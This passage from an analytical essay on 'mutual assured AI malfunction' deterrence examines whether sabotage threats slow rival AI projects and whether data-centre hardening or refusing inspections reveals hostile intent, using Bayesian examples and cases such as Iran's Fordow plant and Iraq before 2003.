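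Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argued in May 2026 that Iran had failed. He thinks the strikes were meant to make investors nervous but could not change the Gulf's real advantages of very long-term government funding, cheap energy and a useful location. Gulf officials told him they would not slow down. He points out that Taiwan built the world's leading chip industry under threat of invasion, and that South Korea began an ambitious industrial programme after the United States signalled in 1969 that it would withdraw some of its troops.

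Those precedents show that a threatened state can build quickly, but not that it builds as quickly as it would without the threat, which is what matters for the burden claim. Soliman also expects American companies to be more cautious than Gulf governments because they answer to shareholders, and he found some of the companies waiting to see how the war would end.

By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 93 per cent of the missiles and 95 per cent of the drones failed to reach a target. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centres against air attack is "eminently feasible at present". These rates are less reassuring for a single large data centre. If each drone has a 5 per cent chance of getting through and Iran sends ten at the same site, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With twenty drones it is about 64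 per cent. Defences concentrated around the site could do better than the regional average, but Iran could also send more drones.

Soliman wrote before the fighting resumed in July, before AWS gave up on some of its sites and before news of the Emirati redesign. These events count against his view that the region's prospects had hardly changed, but they fit his recommendations that Gulf states spread out their data centres, duplicate power and cooling, and plan air defences from the start.

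Soliman mostly argues that the Gulf states will not give up, while the others mostly argue that those states will have to pay more. Both can be right, and together they describe Hendrycks and Khoja's determined racer. There is not yet evidence from the Gulf that protection causes much delay. Soliman even suggests that a more dangerous region could push its governments to build faster.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

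A state could also sabotage a rival through the hardware it sells to them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged features that would let someone disable its H20 chip remotely. Nvidia, which had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits, denied that its chips contained any such feature. At the time, American lawmakers were proposing that exported AI chips report their location, mainly to catch smugglers. Location tracking alone would not let anyone turn a chip off, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder whether Washington might require an off switch next.

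In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, particularly for government work. Advice like this can harm a country even without any sabotage, much as fear of faulty Western technology may have harmed the Soviet Union.

But China had other reasons to give the warning. The government wants Chinese companies to buy chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and a security warning helps those suppliers find customers. The United States had also blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again only in July, so companies that relied on the chip could not be sure of getting more. A regulator worried only about a hidden switch would let companies buy the chips if an inspection found nothing, while one that wanted to promote Chinese chips would discourage purchases whatever the result. The particular concern about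 government work suggests that security was at least part of the motive.

How much computing power companies lost by following the advice depends on what they used instead. Suppose a Chinese developer had planned to get 30 per cent of its computing power from H20 chips. At the fivefold yearly growth assumed earlier, losing all of that share would put it 81 days behind. If domestic chips replaced half of the lost share, it would be about 37 days behind. Only delay caused by fear of sabotage would support the burden claim, and most of the delay might come from the desire to promote domestic chips.

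Even a real delay might not benefit the United States for long. If Chinese companies buy more domestic chips, Chinese chipmakers earn more money to improve their products. China would then be less exposed both to hidden switches and to American export controls.

### A direct test between the United States and China

A direct test of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument would be an American or Chinese AI project that lost time defending itself against a threat of sabotage from the other country. Neither the Gulf case nor the H20 case provides one. The Emirates were not competing with Iran to build superintelligence, and Iran was already firing missiles at them, so they had no reason to doubt its threats. A bare threat between two nuclear powers at peace would be harder to believe, and would therefore probably provoke a weaker response than the one in the Gulf.

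New defences at American data centres would not prove that a rival's threats had prompted them, because companies have several reasons to add protection. Jones reports that, before the war with Iran, a few companies had begun to use bunkers hardened against nuclear attack. A security consultant told her that protection against missiles had "not been the top priority" for data centre owners, who worried more about car bombs and smuggled explosives. The measures that OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2026 show that laboratories also tighten security because of their own models.

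To attribute a delay to a rival's threat, an investigator would need to know when the owner decided on the extra protection and what it would have built otherwise. It would be even better to compare two similar projects, one that missed its opening date after a threat and one that opened on time without being threatened.

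## What hardening and refusing to negotiate show about a rival's intentions

Schedules and budgets may show whether a threat delayed a project, but not why the racer persisted. According to the intent claim, the racer's conduct settles that question. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a racer as belligerent if it hardens its project while rejecting transparency and talks.

Here, a racer is hostile if it wants superintelligence in order to dominate other states, and fearful if it races mainly because it expects another state to dominate it. A government can have both motives. A fearful racer can also be dangerous, because it might lose control of its AI or become more ambitious after winning. But the state making the threat still needs to know which motive is stronger, because a promise of mutual restraint could persuade a fearful racer to slow down, whereas a hostile one would take advantage of it.

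### When an act is evidence of hostility

An act is evidence of hostility only if hostile states do it more often than fearful ones. Locking a front door doesn't show whether someone is a burglar, because burglars and honest people both lock their doors.

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis applied a similar test to weapons. If defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, a peaceful state can buy only defensive ones, and other states can recognise it as peaceful by that choice. Fortifications are the clearest example, because a fort cannot advance into a neighbour's territory. But aggressors also want protection. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once German forts had closed the western border to France. The forts would leave Germany freer to threaten its other neighbours.

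A hardened AI project is ambiguous in the same way. Concrete and air defences can't be used to attack anyone, but the project they protect might produce something that can.

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to ask whether a state has more protection than any plausible danger requires. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, so he wondered what the extra weapons were for. This argument is harder for a state to use once it has hinted that it may strike a rival's data centres, because the rival then has an obvious defensive reason to buy air defences.

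The expense of hardening does not make a rival's intentions clear either. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by paying in advance for something, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that their public will punish them for breaking. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, explains that a costly signal works when it would put off anyone who lacks the resolve the sender wants to prove.

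Burying a data centre costs a fearful government as much as a hostile one, and protects both equally well. The expense might therefore show how determined a government is to race, but it does little to show whether the government is hostile or afraid. Hardening is also not purely a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, because his definition covers only spending that leaves a state's incentive to fight or give in unchanged, and a bunker makes it easier to hold out.

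Quek adds the installment cost, which a state commits itself to paying in the future whatever its rival does. Hardening also has installment costs, because the racer has to pay guards and put up with slower research for as long as the protection lasts. In Quek's experiments, sunk and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high. A few extra guards would therefore be weak evidence of a racer's determination, while a bunker could be strong evidence.

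Both of Fearon's signals do seem to influence politicians' judgements of resolve. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found this effect in a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. But resolve is different from aggression. A state defending its independence may have as much resolve as one trying to take over the world, so a threatener that sees a bunker as proof of aggression is mistaken.

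### How a threat changes what hardening shows

Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of new evidence on an estimate. Here the estimate is the chance that the racer is hostile, and the evidence is that it has hardened its project:

chance that a hardened racer is hostile = (h × a) ÷ (h × a + (1 − h) × b)

In this formula, h is the estimated chance, before the hardening, that the racer is hostile, a is the share of hostile racers that harden, and b is the share of fearful racers that do. The illustrative figures below set h at 30 per cent and a at 90 per cent.

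| Fearful racers that harden | Calculation | Chance that a hardened racer is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14) | 66% |
| 40% | 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.28) | 49% |
| 60% | 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42) | 39% |
| 90% | 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.63) | 30% |

If nobody has made a threat, perhaps only 20 per cent of fearful racers harden. Hardening is then fairly strong evidence of hostility and more than doubles the estimated probability that the rival is hostile. If a threat raises the share of fearful racers who harden to 60 per cent, hardening raises the estimate only from 30 to 39 per cent. If a threat frightened fearful racers into hardening as often as hostile ones, hardening would not change the estimate.

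The threat has much less effect on hostile racers, because nearly all of them would have hardened anyway. Even if they all hardened under the threat, the estimate in the third row would rise only to 42 per cent.

Two of the benefits that Hendrycks and Khoja claim for a threat, slowing racers and revealing their intentions, therefore conflict. A threat slows racers by making them harden when they otherwise would not have. The more racers harden out of fear, the less a threatener can learn about a racer's intentions from seeing it harden. The threatener can still gain from the delay, but it should not also treat the hardening as proof of hostile intentions.

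A government that makes threats may well make this mistake. Jervis observed that states tend to underestimate how much they threaten others. A government that sees its own threat as mild and reasonable will assume that an innocent rival would not need a bunker. It will in effect use the first row of the table when it should use the third, and arrive at 66 per cent instead of 39.

Milder sabotage makes a rival's reasons for hardening less clear. Hendrycks and Khoja hold it against the racer if it hardens "despite intermediate escalations", but a fearful racer would be more likely to harden after someone had interfered with its training runs. Persistence under attack is good evidence that the racer is determined, but it may also mean that the racer thinks stopping would leave it defenceless.

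Hardening would be stronger evidence of hostility if the threat were narrower. If the threatener convincingly promises to attack only an intelligence recursion, a fearful racer that keeps to slower methods has less reason to protect itself. If 25 per cent of fearful racers then hardened, instead of 60 per cent, hardening would raise the estimate to 61 per cent. The threatener would burden fearful racers less but learn more about which racers are hostile.

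Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose formal understandings not to fortify data centres. These would have a similar effect, since a fearful state would have some assurance that its rivals were leaving their own projects exposed, and would lose that assurance if it broke the agreement. If only 5 per cent of fearful racers still hardened, and 60 per cent of hostile ones did, hardening would raise the estimated probability that a rival is hostile to 84 per cent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn that mere rumours of fortification could cause alarm. An agreement would make those rumours more alarming, because they would suggest that a state had broken it.

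### Iran's plant at Fordow

Iran hardened part of its nuclear programme while its enemies were threatening to bomb it, by building its uranium enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or, if it continues for longer, material for a bomb. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about the plant in September 2009. A few days later the American, British and French leaders publicly accused Iran of hiding it.

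Iran had accepted a smaller enrichment plant at Fordow in exchange for better protection. It designed the plant for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, compared with about 50,000 at its main plant at Natanz. President Obama said that Fordow's size and configuration were inconsistent with a peaceful programme. American officials reasoned that the plant was too small to fuel power stations but large enough to make material for a bomb. Iran replied that it needed a reserve plant because other countries had threatened to attack Natanz.

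A small nuclear plant inside a mountain could belong to a weapons programme or to a civilian programme that fears attack. Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, so a state with purely civilian aims might also have wanted a protected reserve. The plant was small partly because small plants are cheaper to put underground, but Western governments treated its size as separate evidence of a weapons programme. Similarly, if an AI racer moved a tenth of its chips into a bunker, the site would be too small to serve many customers and might look like a secret laboratory.

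Iran buried its plant at Fordow and also failed to declare it when construction began. The secrecy was more suspicious than the burial, because a hidden plant would be far more useful to a state that wanted a bomb than a buried plant that inspectors could visit. Since Iran did both, the case cannot show how other governments would have reacted to burial alone.

The UN Security Council imposed further sanctions on Iran in June 2010. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow and accepted close monitoring there. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran resumed enrichment at the site in 2019, and American aircraft bombed it in June 2025. Fordow was inside the same mountain throughout, but foreign governments found it much less alarming while Iran kept to limits that inspectors could check.

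The 2009 suspicions about Fordow may have been correct. Documents that Israel took from an Iranian archive in 2018 suggest that planners originally meant the site to enrich uranium for weapons, although Iran says the documents are fake. If they are genuine, they are much better evidence of Iran's intentions than its decision to build the site inside a mountain.

### Refusing talks and refusing inspectors

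Refusing talks or inspection can be strong evidence of hostility, but its strength depends on what the threatener has offered.

The racer in the third row of the earlier table has hardened under threat and has a 39 per cent chance of being hostile. Suppose 80 per cent of hostile racers refuse inspection. Perhaps 20 per cent of fearful racers refuse if inspection would not expose targets for an attack, and perhaps 60 per cent if it would.

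| Type of inspection | Fearful racers that refuse | Estimate if the racer refuses | Estimate if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes no targets | 20% | 72% | 14% |
| Exposes targets | 60% | 46% | 24% |

The racer's answer to an offer is more informative when the offer is safe for it to accept. If the racer refuses a safe offer, the threatener has good reason to suspect hostility, and if it accepts, the threatener can be considerably less worried. Refusing a dangerous inspection reveals much less, because a state that is only frightened would often refuse too.

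Whether an estimate is high enough to justify an attack depends on the harm that each possible mistake would do:

lowest estimate that justifies attacking = harm from wrongly attacking ÷ (harm from wrongly attacking + harm from wrongly waiting)

If wrongly attacking a fearful racer is twice as bad as wrongly sparing a hostile one, the threatener should attack only if the probability that the racer is hostile is above 67 per cent. An estimate of 72 per cent is just high enough, while 46 per cent is far too low. This assumes that an attack would stop the racer. A less effective attack would require a higher probability.

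The table may still overstate the evidence, because it assumes that fearful racers that harden are no more likely to refuse inspection than those that don't. The same fear could cause both hardening and refusal. If 70 per cent of the fearful racers that have hardened also refuse a dangerous inspection, the estimate after a refusal is only 42 per cent.

Talks are less risky for the racer than inspections. A diplomat can discuss limits on AI without revealing a data centre's weak points, so fear of sabotage explains a refusal to talk less well than a refusal of inspections. But a state may have other reasons to refuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a conflict between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's desire for the best possible deal. A racer that expects to be stronger in a year may decline to negotiate now, whether or not its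 aims are hostile. It may also refuse to negotiate under threat because it does not want to encourage more threats.

Agreeing to talk proves little about a rival's intentions, because a hostile rival can send a delegation to gain time while its research continues. The side threatening sabotage would learn more by offering talks first, and then an inspection the rival could safely accept, than by demanding full access at the start and treating a refusal as proof of guilt.

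### Why inspection can endanger the inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement to limit them could leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors with enough access could remove this fear, but that states won't admit them because an inspector who can confirm that a state isn't cheating may also learn how to attack it.

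In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. Each level of openness gives the monitoring state some chance of detecting secret arming. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

lowest openness that deters cheating ≤ openness ≤ highest openness that is safe

Below the lower limit, the arming state could cheat with too little risk of discovery. Above the upper limit, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would prefer to break the agreement and exploit what it knew. If deterring cheating requires a 70 per cent chance of detection, but anything above 50 per cent would reveal too many weaknesses, no agreement can work, even if both states sincerely want one. If inspections revealed nothing useful for an attack, there would be no upper limit, and in the model the two states would always reach an agreement.

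A state may refuse arms inspections to hide weakness rather than aggressive plans. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections in any agreement on land and air forces, but Britain resisted them. British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how weak Britain was, it might have stopped trusting the British promise to defend it. An AI racer could also refuse inspection because it was weaker than others believed and feared that the truth would invite pressure or drive away allies.

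In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused. American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed American stealth technology, radar and industrial methods to Soviet spies. If unwillingness to accept inspections were a sign of belligerence, a Soviet observer would have had to conclude that the United States was belligerent too.

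The two sides solved the problem by narrowing the inspections. Under their 1987 treaty, the United States could use a sensor at a Soviet factory to check whether missiles leaving it were of the forbidden type, without learning the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the United States judged that it could detect enough of them.

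Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick, similar to permitted work and carried out alongside other secrets. An intelligence recursion fits this description closely. It could use the same chips as an ordinary AI service, and an inspector looking for it might see model weights, research methods, and the layout of power and cooling equipment. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian technology, which would rule out the simpler solution of banning large data centres.

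The threat of sabotage may give a state leverage to demand inspections, but it also reduces how much a racer can safely reveal. A racer would be right to worry about showing its cooling system to a state that has threatened to attack it. Inspection can therefore become more valuable to a fearful racer, because accepting it could avert an attack, but also more dangerous, because it could help the other state prepare one. Which effect is stronger depends on what the inspectors would see.

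Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, citing Coe and Vaynman's work, propose getting round this problem by using AI systems as inspectors, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". An AI verifier inside the data centre would analyse the code and commands running there and report only whether the site was creating new, destabilising models. It would serve much the same purpose as the sensor at the missile factory, although recognising a forbidden kind of research is much harder than recognising a missile.

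Each side would also need to trust the verifier. The racer would have to be sure that the verifier wasn't secretly sending out information, and the threatener would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with it. An international body could run the verifier, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival may infiltrate a neutral inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

Refusing inspection is also harder to interpret when a racer relies on concealment. Satellites can already find a very large data centre, so inspecting it would not give away its location. But if the racer protects its chips mainly by hiding them, even a perfectly discreet verifier would expose the site. The most cautious racers might then have the most reason to refuse inspection, and the threatener could mistake their caution for hostility.

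### Iraq before the war of 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and admit inspectors. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them. The United States invaded in March 2003, largely because it believed that Iraq still had such weapons or was developing them. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

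Gregory Koblentz's work helps explain why Iraq would obstruct inspectors if it had no weapons to hide. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence officers had joined earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal forbidden work, so inspectors needed to search them, but a search would also have revealed how he protected himself. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or this office.

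High-ranking American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting its government. In the terms of the earlier table, the officials interpreted Iraq's refusals as if inspections exposed no targets, even though Saddam himself was a target they could expose.

Iraq's past made the mistake easier to make. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, and investigators learned of parts of them only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. American analysts therefore did not expect to find clear evidence, and its absence did not reassure them. If analysts had thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Iraq had forbidden weapons, and that it could hide them from inspectors nine times out of ten, finding nothing would have lowered their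 estimate only to 68 per cent.

By late 2002 Iraq had become more cooperative. UN inspectors returned in November, and in January 2003 their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq was generally giving them access. But he said Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament and had left important questions about its old weapons unanswered. In March he reported more active cooperation, less than two weeks before the invasion began. Iraq could open a building at short notice, but because its records were incomplete, it was much harder to prove that it had destroyed weapons years earlier. An AI racer could have a similar problem if inspectors asked it to prove that no copy of a deleted model existed.

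Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections if they had not endangered the regime, and that accepting them would have prevented the war. The second claim is less certain, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have found another reason to attack him. He also had reason to doubt that full disclosure would save him.

Iraq is also a better example of misjudging weapons than of misjudging intentions. Saddam planned to restart the programmes once the UN lifted its sanctions, so officials who thought him hostile were not entirely wrong. But they wrongly inferred from his refusals that the weapons already existed. A threatener could make the same mistake about AI by correctly judging that a rival wants superintelligence and then wrongly concluding that a closed data centre must be about to produce it.

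### A racer that leaves its project exposed

If hardening is some evidence of hostility, leaving a project exposed should be some evidence against it. With the earlier figures, 10 per cent of hostile racers and 40 per cent of fearful ones stay unprotected after a threat. An unprotected racer therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, down from 30. But this reassuring result depends on why racers decline to harden.

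A racer that leaves its project vulnerable may be deliberately showing restraint, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend. The vulnerability is a good sign only if the racer could have protected itself. If full protection is as burdensome as Hendrycks and Khoja think, many racers will go without it for reasons unrelated to restraint.

Alternatively, the racer may not believe the threat. Its data centres look the same as those of a restrained state, but it has conceded nothing. A threatener that mistakes disbelief for restraint may think its threat has worked, and be surprised when the racer begins an intelligence recursion.

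The racer may also have chosen speed over safety, hoping to finish before anyone can stop it. This is the most dangerous explanation, and it could be common among hostile racers. If 30 per cent of hostile racers, rather than 10 per cent, left their projects unprotected for this or other reasons, the chance that an unprotected racer was hostile would be 24 per cent, not much lower than the original 30 per cent.

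The racer's other behaviour may help distinguish these motives. A restrained racer should be willing to accept a safe inspection and avoid recursion. One that does not believe the threat would probably start protecting itself after a minor act of sabotage, while one relying on speed would put its resources into recursion whether or not anybody interfered. The threatener could test the racer with a small attack, but that would destroy some of the trust a restrained racer was trying to build.

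Weak security at American AI companies may not reflect government policy, because private companies decide how much to spend on it. Chinese analysts would be unwise to treat those decisions as a sign of what the US government intends. If the government later required better security, this might look like preparation for a race even if officials were only correcting years of neglect.

### Seeing a rival's project at all

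The threatener may have to judge whether a racer has hardened from satellite images, informants and guesses, rather than seeing it directly as we have assumed so far. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China will struggle to observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. AI Frontiers is an online magazine that Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds.

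Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest things for an outsider to count, but progress also depends on better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model surprised senior American officials because DeepSeek had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American developers. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and may be spread over many laboratories and sites. More intensive spying could make matters worse, because the target cannot easily tell whether a spy wants to monitor its work or steal it.

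Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or the United States might miss a new model design and fail to react until China had superintelligence. Since the second mistake could be irreversible, a frightened government might accept many false alarms to avoid it.

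Hardening is also weaker evidence of hostility when it cannot be observed reliably. Suppose intelligence agencies report hardening in 80 per cent of cases where it has happened and in 15 per cent of cases where it has not. Without a threat, a report of hardening raises the estimated probability that the rival is hostile from 30 to 53 per cent, compared with 66 per cent if the hardening were certain. With a threat, the report raises it to 37 per cent, compared with 39. The difference is larger without a threat because most fearful racers have not hardened, so false reports of hardening are more common among them.

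Secrecy is not good evidence of hostility either. Arnold expects both countries to use extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage, and perhaps to spread false information that understates their progress. He considers this rational because a racer that seems to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged. China's political system is closed and its leading AI companies have close ties to the government, so outsiders should expect secrecy there even in a project with modest aims. Similar secrecy at an American company would be more unusual and would therefore reveal more.

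Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but reply that this is a problem for any race to superintelligence, not just for MAIM. That is a reasonable defence of deterrence in general, but it doesn't support the claim about intent, because a state that cannot see clearly what its rival is doing cannot have "ample confirmation" of why the rival is doing it.

Direct contact between governments could correct some of these mistakes. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. In its statement the following day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue",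 according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The difference may be only diplomatic wording, but the two governments could hold talks about AI in general without discussing superintelligence.

It is too soon in early October to judge either government by how it behaves in the dialogue. Joining requires little, so a hostile government would probably join too. If 85 per cent of hostile states and 95 per cent of fearful ones would take part, learning that a government had joined would lower the estimated probability that it is hostile only from 30 to 28 per cent. The incident channel could be useful sooner, because a government that sees a rival's data centre suddenly go offline, or its own training run fail, could ask what happened before deciding that somebody had attacked. If either country offered to let the other test a discreet verifier at one working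 data centre, the offer and the reply would each reveal more about that government's intentions than its attendance does.
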